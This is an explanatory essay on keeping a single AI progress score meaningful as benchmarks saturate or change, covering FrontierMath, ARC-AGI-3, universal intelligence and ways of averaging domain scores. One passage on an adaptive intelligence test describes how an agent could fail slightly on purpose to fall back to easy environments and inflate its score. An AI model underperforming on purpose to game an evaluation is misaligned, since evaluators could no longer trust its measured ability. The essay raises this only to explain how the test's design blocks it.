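# Measuring progress toward general intelligence with a single number when the tests keep changing

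## Why changing tests break a progress score

A progress score for artificial intelligence is a single number that tracks how capable AI systems have become, much as a price index tracks the cost of living. It is nearly always calculated from results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A typical benchmark is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a system can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. The score is the percentage of problems answered correctly, with missing answers counted as wrong.

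Much of the demand for a single number arises because several AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. Researchers do not agree on a definition, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports. The disagreement began to matter in practice on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company thinks the model likely marks the start of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. ARC Prize, a foundation whose puzzle games Astra had just mastered, praised the result but declined to call it AGI.

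The available aggregate scores (single numbers computed from results on several tests) did not settle how much Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a new record, and Sol scored 162. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models 61 on a different index. The two indices combine different tests, so both could be right.

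Forecasters, funders, laboratories and regulators all make comparisons over years, but the tests seldom last that long. Forecasters want a series they can extrapolate and a question that someone can later settle. Funders have to judge whether more money is still buying better systems. Laboratories compare each new model with the last one before they release it. Regulators mostly have a problem of definition. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out to Scientific American that some government policies refer to AGI, and that the meaning of the term could change how those policies apply.

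### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI, this usually takes one to three years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the process for MMLU, a 2020 test of general knowledge covering subjects from genetics to international law. GPT-3, the best model when the test was published, scored 43.9%, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93%, and the leading models were clustered just below that. In early 2025 MMLU's lead author helped write a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model initially scored 13.4%. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results.

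In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found high saturation on 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the amount by which chance alone would move it. If R is that ratio, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top scores are within noise of each other and close to 0 when they are well apart. They class an index of 0.7 or higher as high saturation.

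The count of "nearly half" depends heavily on one choice. To keep very large tests from dominating the analysis, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the leader scores 90% and the fifth system 88%. Treated as 100 questions, the test gets an index of about 0.82 and counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the same gap is more than four standard errors wide and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five categories. It seems safe to conclude that some benchmarks are far more saturated than others, but the "nearly half" figure is much less certain.

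Scores flatten as systems improve partly because they cannot exceed 100%, and errors in the answer key make them flatten sooner. Small tests also stop distinguishing between systems earlier. Developers can aim at a fixed test, and its questions can leak into their models' training text. In the study, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, although the trend with age was modest and not statistically significant on its own. Keeping questions secret gave no visible protection, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against secrecy.

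### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to stay difficult for AI models. When models began to solve problems in its first three tiers, Epoch AI added a fourth, with 50 problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the new problems. Each spent some weeks on research in their own field, then condensed the result into a question that a computer could check. Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades. According to the article, the best score was about 5% at the launch on July 11, 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which works out to 40 of the 41 problems in the private set. It also solved the last problem that no earlier system had solved, and Epoch AI declared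 the tier saturated.

In between, GPT-5 Pro had reached 13%, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. A line drawn through these scores would be misleading because they do not all come from the same test. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they read and write) for each problem, and it reran only a selection of recent models. In January 2026 it found faults affecting two problems and adjusted earlier scores. After a full audit, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, released on June 12, 2026, corrected 12 problems in the tier and removed seven.

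Digital Applied (2026) notes that models ranked much as before on the corrected version, but all scored higher. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% before the audit and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% after it, so the gap reflects both a better model and a better answer key. The two published scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, forecasters answering *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* at one point put the chance of a score reaching 90% by the end of 2026 at 4%, and they favoured a range of 60–70%. The question's rules allow for an updated test "with comparable difficulty" but leave open what happens when correcting errors makes the test easier to score well on, so a forecaster could have judged the pace of AI progress correctly and still missed the answer.

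### Three systems and two tests

A hypothetical example shows the basic problem. Systems A and B take a test. A harder test then replaces it, and B and C take the new one.

| System | Old test | Harder replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | no result |
| B | 90% | 30% |
| C | no result | 50% |

A plot of the best published score falls from 90% to 50%, even though the best system has improved. B beat A on the old test, and C beat B on the new one.

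Only B took both tests. Adding the 60 points that B lost on the new test to C's score would give C an impossible 110% on the old one, so comparing A with C requires some other assumption about how difficulty affects scores. Statisticians who work on school examinations and price indices have methods for choosing one. With any of these methods, anything unusual about B's performance affects the comparison between A and C. If B happens to be bad at the new test's format, C will look further ahead of A than it is. Chance also affects the comparison, since C's 20-point lead over B on a 50-question test is only about two standard errors.

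Links between real tests can be even weaker. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, introduces a harder test made up of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. The other four systems scored 0%, which doesn't show how far short each one fell. A chart of the best score on Epoch AI's newest mathematics test would have dropped from 97.6% to 3% when the test changed, even though both scores came from GPT-6 Astra.

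### Other ways the conditions change

Test authors sometimes replace the tasks without intending to make them harder. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it but 39.0% on a fresh set of flaws from June to August 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. OpenAI made the fresh set because the older flaws might have been in the models' training data. That may explain the drops, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

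A test designed to be harder usually differs from its predecessor in other ways too. ARC Prize replaced its first two sets of puzzles with ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model the foundation tested at launch scored below 1%. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that new reasoning benchmarks must now give up at least one convenience: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, or human experts who outperform the models. If he is right, each replacement changes what a progress score measures as well as how hard it is to score well.

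Adding a domain to a test can lower a system's average score even if the system has not changed. A system that scores 90% in each of two domains averages 90%. If a third domain is added and the system scores 30% in it, the average falls to 70%.

A score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own way of preserving the model's reasoning between moves. The effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, made a large difference with the standard harness (17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum) but hardly any with the other.

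ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which result should count. ARC Prize wants a common, minimal interface so that it can compare companies fairly, and thinks a future AGI should manage with it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for testing models as customers use them. Two settings from OpenAI's products had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize now reports both results, which seems right, but a single progress score still needs a rule for choosing between them.

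In competitive games, the opponents are part of the test. A system that wins 60% of its matches this year may win 40% next year against stronger rivals, even if its own play hasn't changed.

### What a progress score has to do

The first requirement is continuity, which means that replacing the tests should not change a system's score if its model, tools and effort setting stay the same. Corrections need separate treatment, because a score based on a faulty answer key should not be preserved. Evaluators should recalculate past results where possible and mark a break in the record where it is not.

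A score also needs independence from the field, meaning a system's number should not change because somebody adds or removes other systems. A rank fails this requirement because a system in third place drops to fourth when a better one appears. The score also needs sensitivity at the frontier, meaning it must distinguish the best current systems from each other. This requires a steady supply of harder tasks, and every new batch puts continuity at risk.

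A progress score also needs a unit that readers can interpret. The numbers on the Epoch Capabilities Index mean nothing by themselves, so Epoch AI translates them into expected scores on familiar tests. In one set of its figures, the original GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index. It solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% of a mock competition paper. GPT-5, at 150, solved 87% of the competition paper and 25% of FrontierMath's first three tiers.

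Readers also need to know what arithmetic a score's unit allows. Temperature is the usual illustration. "Cold, warm, hot" is an ordinal scale, which gives only the order. Celsius is an interval scale, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because zero is just the freezing point of water. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, so 200 kelvin is twice 100 kelvin. A benchmark percentage is a ratio scale for counting solved tasks, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of ability, since going from 5% to 10% need not take the same improvement as going from 90% to 95%. Whether any AI scale has equal intervals is disputed.

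A progress score resists gaming if a developer cannot raise it without improving the system's general ability. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has access to and 55% of the held-back ones. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the result cannot rule out a small advantage. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made this comparison without the held-back set.

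Finally, the score needs a stated uncertainty range, which can be wide. METR, a research group in California, rates AI systems by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Lee reports that METR's estimate for the model Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show its upper limit. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to eight hours or to 20.

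## Deciding what the number should stand for

A score could meet all of these requirements and still measure something nobody wanted to know, so designers have to choose a quantity before they choose a method. That choice can change the result even when the test data stay the same. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, gave seven open language models the same eight tasks and estimated the skills behind the answers with two statistical methods, only one of which included world knowledge as a separate skill. That method gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning, because missing knowledge explained some of the wrong answers.

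### Universal intelligence

The broadest quantity anyone has proposed is performance on every possible task. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program, and an environment is the situation it acts in. The two take turns: the environment supplies an observation and a numerical reward, the agent acts, and the cycle repeats. In chess, the observation is the board, and the reward might come only with a win. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

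Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, with one restriction on rewards.

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. It is an expectation because both the agent and the environment may behave partly at random. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so the total is always finite and they don't have to decide separately how much a reward now is worth compared with a reward later.

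K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost never has a description much shorter than itself. The length depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language the description uses.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights would never add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

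A toy case with three environments and two invented agents shows how strongly the weights favour simplicity.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward of agent P | Reward of agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.2500 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 7 bits | 0.0078 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.238 | 0.188 |

Q does far better in two of the three environments, and its unweighted average is 0.77 against 0.40 for P. P still gets the higher score because the simplest environment carries 78% of the total weight and the most complex one about 2%.

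The full sum is weighted just as unevenly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimated in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight. Samuel Alexander made the same point in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), noting that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

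Complexity is also a poor guide to difficulty. Legg and Hutter themselves describe a highly complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing performs perfectly in it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Anyone who agrees can keep the sum but will need another way to choose the weights.

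Universal intelligence is attractive as a progress score because no new test can alter it. Any benchmark a computer can run, including one not yet invented, is already one of the environments in the sum, so an unchanged agent keeps its score. The score also doesn't depend on how other agents perform, because no other agent appears in the formula. Legg and Hutter contrast this with IQ, which compares a person with a population and, if applied to machines, would shift whenever the population of machines improved.

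The formula also ranks some familiar systems sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can do nothing else. A crude program that records which action has worked best after each observation scores higher because it can use regularities in many environments.

Nobody can calculate the score, however, because no program can calculate K. Showing that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and there is no general method for identifying which ones. Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it with randomness. Statisticians can check a sequence for many kinds of pattern but never for all of them. If they defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passes.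 Defining intelligence by a fixed benchmark has the same weakness.

### Turning the definition into a test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided the problem by sampling. They generated random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, and treated each program as an environment. Random generation produces a given short program more often than a given long one, so simple environments get more weight without anyone calculating K. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They ran each remaining program twice, swapping gains and losses the second time, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

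They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as they expected. The random agent came last, and an agent that ignored its observations came just above it. Above those were three standard learning algorithms, in order of increasing sophistication, and first was MC-AIXI, an agent that builds a more elaborate model of its environment. MC-AIXI learned slowly and did less well against the others in shorter trials, so the ranking depended partly on the length of the trial.

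This evidence is encouraging but modest, because all the agents were fairly simple learning programs and the researchers already had a good idea of how they would rank. Legg and Veness also discuss a 2011 prototype that placed people and programs in small environments whose states were randomly connected. The people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect that such patterns suit algorithms better than people. If so, a score can be fair to every kind of agent in principle and still reveal little about how well an agent does the tasks people care about.

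### How the reference machine can decide the ranking

Changing the programming language changes the length of every description. If a second language needs a 20-bit translator to run programs written in the first, an environment's complexity can rise by up to 20 bits, and its weight can fall by a factor of about a million. This constant matters here because environments with short descriptions carry nearly all the weight. Mathematicians often ignore such constants because they hardly matter for very long descriptions. If a different language describes the third environment in the table in 2 bits and the first in 7, Q scores 0.285 and P scores 0.045, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

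In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that changing the reference machine can take an agent from the highest possible universal intelligence score to nearly zero. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, which gets the highest possible score if the score uses the same reference machine as AIXI. They imagined an environment in which the agent's first action determines all its later reward. The agent gets none if it makes the move AIXI would make, and the maximum if it makes any other move. If the score instead uses a reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999. By a related construction, they showed that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference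 machine.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of what makes a machine natural. A test could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Legg and Veness found that small changes to their BF setup made little difference, so ordinary programming languages might give similar rankings, although they tried only one language. In practice, choosing a reference machine is much like choosing the benchmarks and weights for an ordinary average, except that readers can inspect a list of benchmarks and argue about it.

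### A test that adapts to the system

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a version that could test anything from a simple program to a superhuman system, and that testers could stop at any time. Their anytime intelligence test adjusts its difficulty as it goes, like some computerised school exams, because most of the test would go to trivial environments if they were sampled using Legg and Hutter's weights. The test also replaces K with a related measure that can be calculated because it takes running time into account.

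The test starts with a complexity of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond. At each step, the tester picks an environment of about the current complexity that is new to the agent, and the agent interacts with it until time runs out. The agent's average reward lies between −1 and 1, and acting at random earns zero on average. The tester then multiplies the complexity by 1 plus half the average reward, so a reward of 0.5 raises a complexity of 8 to 10, and a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 6. The time limit grows by half at every step to give slower agents, such as people, a chance to respond, and it passes one second after 35 environments. The final score is the average reward over all the environments.

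Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's rule ties the change in complexity to the size of the reward, which prevents an obvious way of gaming the test. If any failure sent an agent back to easy environments, it could fail slightly on purpose, collect high rewards there, and repeat. Under their rule, a large drop in complexity requires a large negative reward, which lowers the final score.

Averaging the rewards could give a strong agent and a weak one similar scores. If an agent has a firm limit on the complexity it can handle, a long test will keep returning it to that limit, where its gains and losses roughly cancel out. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect agents to keep finding exploitable patterns even in very complex environments, which would prevent this, but they left this expectation to be confirmed. They treat the complexity the agent reached only as extra information about how the test went, though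 reporting it would seem a natural remedy.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He argues that skill itself is only the product of intelligence. A developer who knows the task in advance can obtain almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, and neither shows that the system could cope with something new. By Chollet's measure, a system does well if it becomes skilled at tasks very unlike those it has met before, starting with little relevant knowledge and using little experience. Suppose two systems learn a new card game and both reach an 80% win rate, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20,000. They would get the same performance score, but Chollet's measure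 would rate the first as far more intelligent.

The tasks in such a test have to be new to both the system and its developers. The testers have to control how much practice each system gets and list all the prior knowledge that the tasks assume. For a fair comparison with people, Chollet would limit that knowledge to what humans appear to have from birth. He takes his list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge: objects and how they move, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. He excludes language and arrows because people have to learn what they mean. The ARC-AGI puzzles are based on these rules.

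Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about scope. He argues that a measure of general intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and that the range relevant to humans is the only one researchers can currently assess meaningfully. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which helps people run, swim and climb but would be no use on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

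Using Chollet's definition to produce a progress score raises two difficulties. First, tasks are no longer new once developers have studied them, so the test has to keep changing and somebody has to connect each version to the last. Second, Chollet says that systems with more knowledge than the test assumes should not take it, and a language model trained on a large part of the internet clearly has more. If it takes the test anyway, its score measures how well it handles unfamiliar tasks but not how much experience it needed to gain that ability.

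Critics have also questioned whether learning efficiency is all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures everything people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built on Chollet's definition could end up measuring aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. That criticism seems fair, though it applies more to the available tests than to the definition, which allows any range of tasks.

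### Could progress be invisible, or too rich for one number?

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, and his colleagues have argued that partial progress toward general intelligence may not show in any test of its parts. They think general intelligence depends on memory, reasoning, perception and other components working together. A system that lacks one component may perform poorly even if the rest are nearly finished, while a narrow program built for the test does better. Suppose that overall performance is the product of four components. With three at 0.9 and one at 0.05, the result is about 0.04, so a project could be three-quarters complete and still score near zero. Raising the last component to 0.9 lifts the result to 0.66.

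Legg and Hutter agree that narrow programs can do misleadingly well. They note that a collection of specialised algorithms might earn a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else. But their examples count against the stronger claim that partial progress is invisible. When they gave a simple learning agent a longer memory, and then the ability to look one step further ahead, its universal intelligence rose each time. Scores on FrontierMath also rose in stages over fourteen months. Neither example rules out a different kind of system that improves suddenly. If one is under development, a low score would still describe its present performance correctly, but it wouldn't measure how much work remains. Developers who expect a sudden jump could make the claim testable by stating in advance which missing component will produce it.

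In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) doubts that real numbers can represent every kind of reward. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive number, however small, will add up to more than any other number, however large. Some values lack this property. For example, a judge might consider one proof of a major theorem better than any number of correctly sorted emails. If each email earns 0.001 points and the proof earns 1,000, then 1,000,001 emails outscore the proof. Giving the proof more points only raises the number of emails needed. Alexander argues that an AGI should be able to handle tasks with this kind of reward, and that systems trained on ordinary numerical rewards will therefore probably not become AGI. Universal intelligence also adds up numerical rewards, so it cannot represent such tasks faithfully either.

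A scale with shrinking steps can preserve the order. If n sorted emails earn 1 − 1/(n + 1) points and the theorem earns 1, no number of emails will earn as much as the theorem. Scores can also preserve any consistent ranking of computer programs, because there are only as many possible programs as there are whole numbers, and real numbers can represent any ranking of that many items. But equal differences in score no longer mean equal differences in achievement. The first email adds 0.5 points and the hundredth adds about 0.0001. Alexander's argument is therefore a problem for an interval scale but not for an ordinal one, and it matters only to people who think that some achievements outweigh any amount of others. His earlier paper on ultrafilters avoids scores by treating environments as voters that choose between two agents.

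### Four quantities to choose from

Designers choose between average reward, learning efficiency, likeness to human abilities and useful work. To see how these differ, suppose a developer trains a model on millions of accounting records. The model can then do most bookkeeping, but it is no better at anything else.

If the number is an average reward or success rate, it measures how well a system does on a particular set of tasks, weighted in a particular way. If the system improves at accounting, for example, its score rises in proportion to the weight of accounting in the test. An average is the easiest quantity to calculate, and most benchmark scores are of this kind. A statistical estimate of ability is a more elaborate version of the same measure. The drawback is that readers can't interpret the number without seeing the list of tasks and weights.

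Learning efficiency would not rise, since the model needed a vast amount of data to gain one skill. Readers can use this number to judge how a system is likely to cope with work that nobody has prepared it for, but it can differ sharply from how useful the system is now. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. A score for learning efficiency might rank a four-year-old above an experienced accountant, which is reasonable if the question is who would learn a new language faster.

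A measure of likeness to human abilities would barely rise if a system improved only at bookkeeping, which draws on a small part of what people can do. One recent proposal of this type scores AI systems in ten cognitive domains. The human level is a natural target for such a measure, but the number becomes less informative once systems pass that level in most domains. It also requires tests that capture the same abilities in machines as in people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) argue in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that human IQ tests don't meet this requirement. A 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind grades systems from "emerging" to "superhuman" by comparing them with people, but it does not specify which tasks to use. People also disagree about which abilities to include. According to Melanie Mitchell, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when it became clear that machines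 would keep struggling with them.

If a system learned bookkeeping, a score for useful work would rise more than other kinds of score, because companies spend a great deal on bookkeeping. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of useful work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A designer can measure such work by the hours people would need to do it or the money they would earn. Either figure is easier to interpret than an abstract score, but it can rise steeply when a system masters one large occupation without becoming more general. It also depends on the economy. If automated bookkeeping became nearly free, a score based on current prices would fall even though the model worked as well as before.

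## Combining results from different domains

Whichever quantity designers choose, they usually have to measure it in several domains and combine the results, and the method of combining them can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system A scores 90, 90 and 10 in three domains, and system B scores 60 in all three. A simple average puts A ahead, 63.3 to 60. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, puts B ahead, 60 to 43.3.

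To combine test results into one number, a designer has to put the scores on a common scale, give each domain a weight and choose a type of mean. Any of these choices can change which of two systems ranks higher.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

Guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a raw score of 25% shows no ability. The usual correction subtracts the chance score and divides by the gap between chance and a perfect score, which here gives (raw score − 25) / 75. If the third domain uses such a test, A's 10 comes from a raw score of 32.5%, and B's 60 comes from 70%. Without the correction, A's weakness looks much smaller, and even the geometric mean favours A, by 64.1 to 63.2. But the correction gives a negative score to a system that does worse than chance. A geometric mean can't handle negative scores, so designers have to replace them with zero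 or a small positive number.

Designers can also use people as the reference. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes scoring people and AI systems on ten cognitive faculties and describing each system by where it falls among the people, for example above the median in all ten. New AI systems can't change these percentiles. However, a percentile stops rising once a system outscores everyone in the human sample, and equal percentile gains don't represent equal improvements in skill. If skill follows a bell curve, going from the 89th percentile to the 99th takes more than four times as much improvement as going from the 50th to the 60th.

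Some designers compare the systems with each other instead. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, covers 83 models and 67 datasets. For each dataset, it calculates how many standard deviations each model scores above or below the average (the model's z-score), then averages each model's z-scores across datasets. This prevents datasets with widely spread results from dominating the average, but it makes each model's score depend on which other models were tested.

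If A and B are the only systems, A's z-scores are +1, +1 and −1, so A averages 0.33 and B averages −0.33. If a weak system that scores 0, 0 and 35 is added, A's average falls to 0.30 and B's rises to 0.59. B overtakes A because a third system did badly, which violates independence from the field. A designer can avoid this by always calculating z-scores with the averages and standard deviations of the same starting group of systems.

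### Choosing the weights

With an arithmetic mean, A scores higher than B only if the third domain has less than 37.5% of the weight. Equal weighting gives it 33.3%, so raising its weight by about 4.2 percentage points would eliminate A's lead.

Designers sometimes set weights without meaning to. If the third domain has two benchmarks and the others have one each, a plain average of the four results gives A 50 and B 60. Averaging within each domain first keeps the third from counting twice. Artificial Analysis weights categories rather than individual tests, and version 4.0 of its index gives equal weight to agents, programming, scientific reasoning and a general category, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.2 led that version with 50 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48. With gaps this small, slightly different weights could have produced a different leader.

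Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. If the systems all score between 88 and 92 in one domain and between 10 and 60 in another, the domain with the wider spread will mostly determine the ranking. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty, which it calls commensurability. Putting a legal score and a quantitative score on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't show that a gain of 0.05 is the same amount of improvement in both. Even if it is, the designer still has to decide whether a gain in one domain should make up for a failure in another (compensation), and does so by choosing which mean to use.

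### Choosing the mean

| Way of combining | A (90, 90, 10) | B (60, 60, 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63.3 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 43.3 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 24.5 | 60 |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 |

All four belong to one family, the generalised means. For scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, the generalised mean is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The generalized mean combines domain scores using an exponent, p. A p of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and a p of −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls toward negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score. The lower p is, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one.

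One way to choose a mean is by what it should predict. Suppose the scores are success rates. If users bring tasks from the three domains equally often, A will complete 63.3% of them, the arithmetic mean. If every job requires one success in each domain, and failures are independent, A will finish 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% of jobs and B will finish 21.6%. The geometric mean ranks the systems in the same order because it is the cube root of that product. If the scores are instead speeds in tasks per hour, and each system has to do the same number of tasks in every domain, A will average 24.5 tasks per hour, the harmonic mean. So whether one of these means is right for general intelligence depends on how abilities combine in the work a system does.

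### Earlier arguments about computers and countries

Computer engineers had this argument in the 1980s. They timed machines on several programs, compared each time with a reference machine's, and averaged the ratios. *How not to lie with statistics*, a 1986 paper by Philip Fleming and John Wallace, argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that engineers should use the geometric mean instead.

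Averaging score ratios with the arithmetic mean can change which of two AI systems looks better, depending on which one is the reference. If B scores 0.67, 0.67 and 6 times as high as A in three domains, the ratios average 2.44, so B looks more than twice as good as A. With B as the reference, A's ratios are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.17, which average 1.06, so A looks slightly better than B. The geometric mean makes B 1.39 times as good as A whichever system is the reference.

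Other engineers objected that consistency is not enough, because a geometric mean of running times doesn't measure how long anyone waits. Suppose one machine runs two programs in 1 second and 100 seconds, and another takes 10 seconds for each. Both have a geometric mean of 10 seconds, but the first takes 101 seconds to finish both programs and the second takes 20. These engineers preferred an arithmetic mean for times and a harmonic mean for speeds, weighted by how much each program matters. Their objection seems right for scores with a physical unit such as seconds, but benchmark percentages usually have no such unit, so it is harder to say what their total would mean.

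The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010. Its designers wanted to prevent a good result in one dimension from fully making up for a poor result in another. Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, objected that the new formula placed much less value on longer lives in poor countries than in rich ones. In a geometric mean, the value of an extra point in any dimension is inversely proportional to the score already there. Very poor countries have low income scores, so a little economic growth raises their index a lot. Ravallion warned that a poor country's index could improve while its life expectancy was falling.

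If an AI system improves from 10 to 11 in its weak domain and drops from 90 to 82 in a strong one, the geometric mean of its scores still rises slightly. A geometric mean therefore also lets gains in one domain offset losses in another, but at a rate that depends on the system's existing scores. Designers who adopt one should check whether they would accept those trades.

### The ten-domain AGI score

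The best-known attempt to apply an average to general intelligence is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

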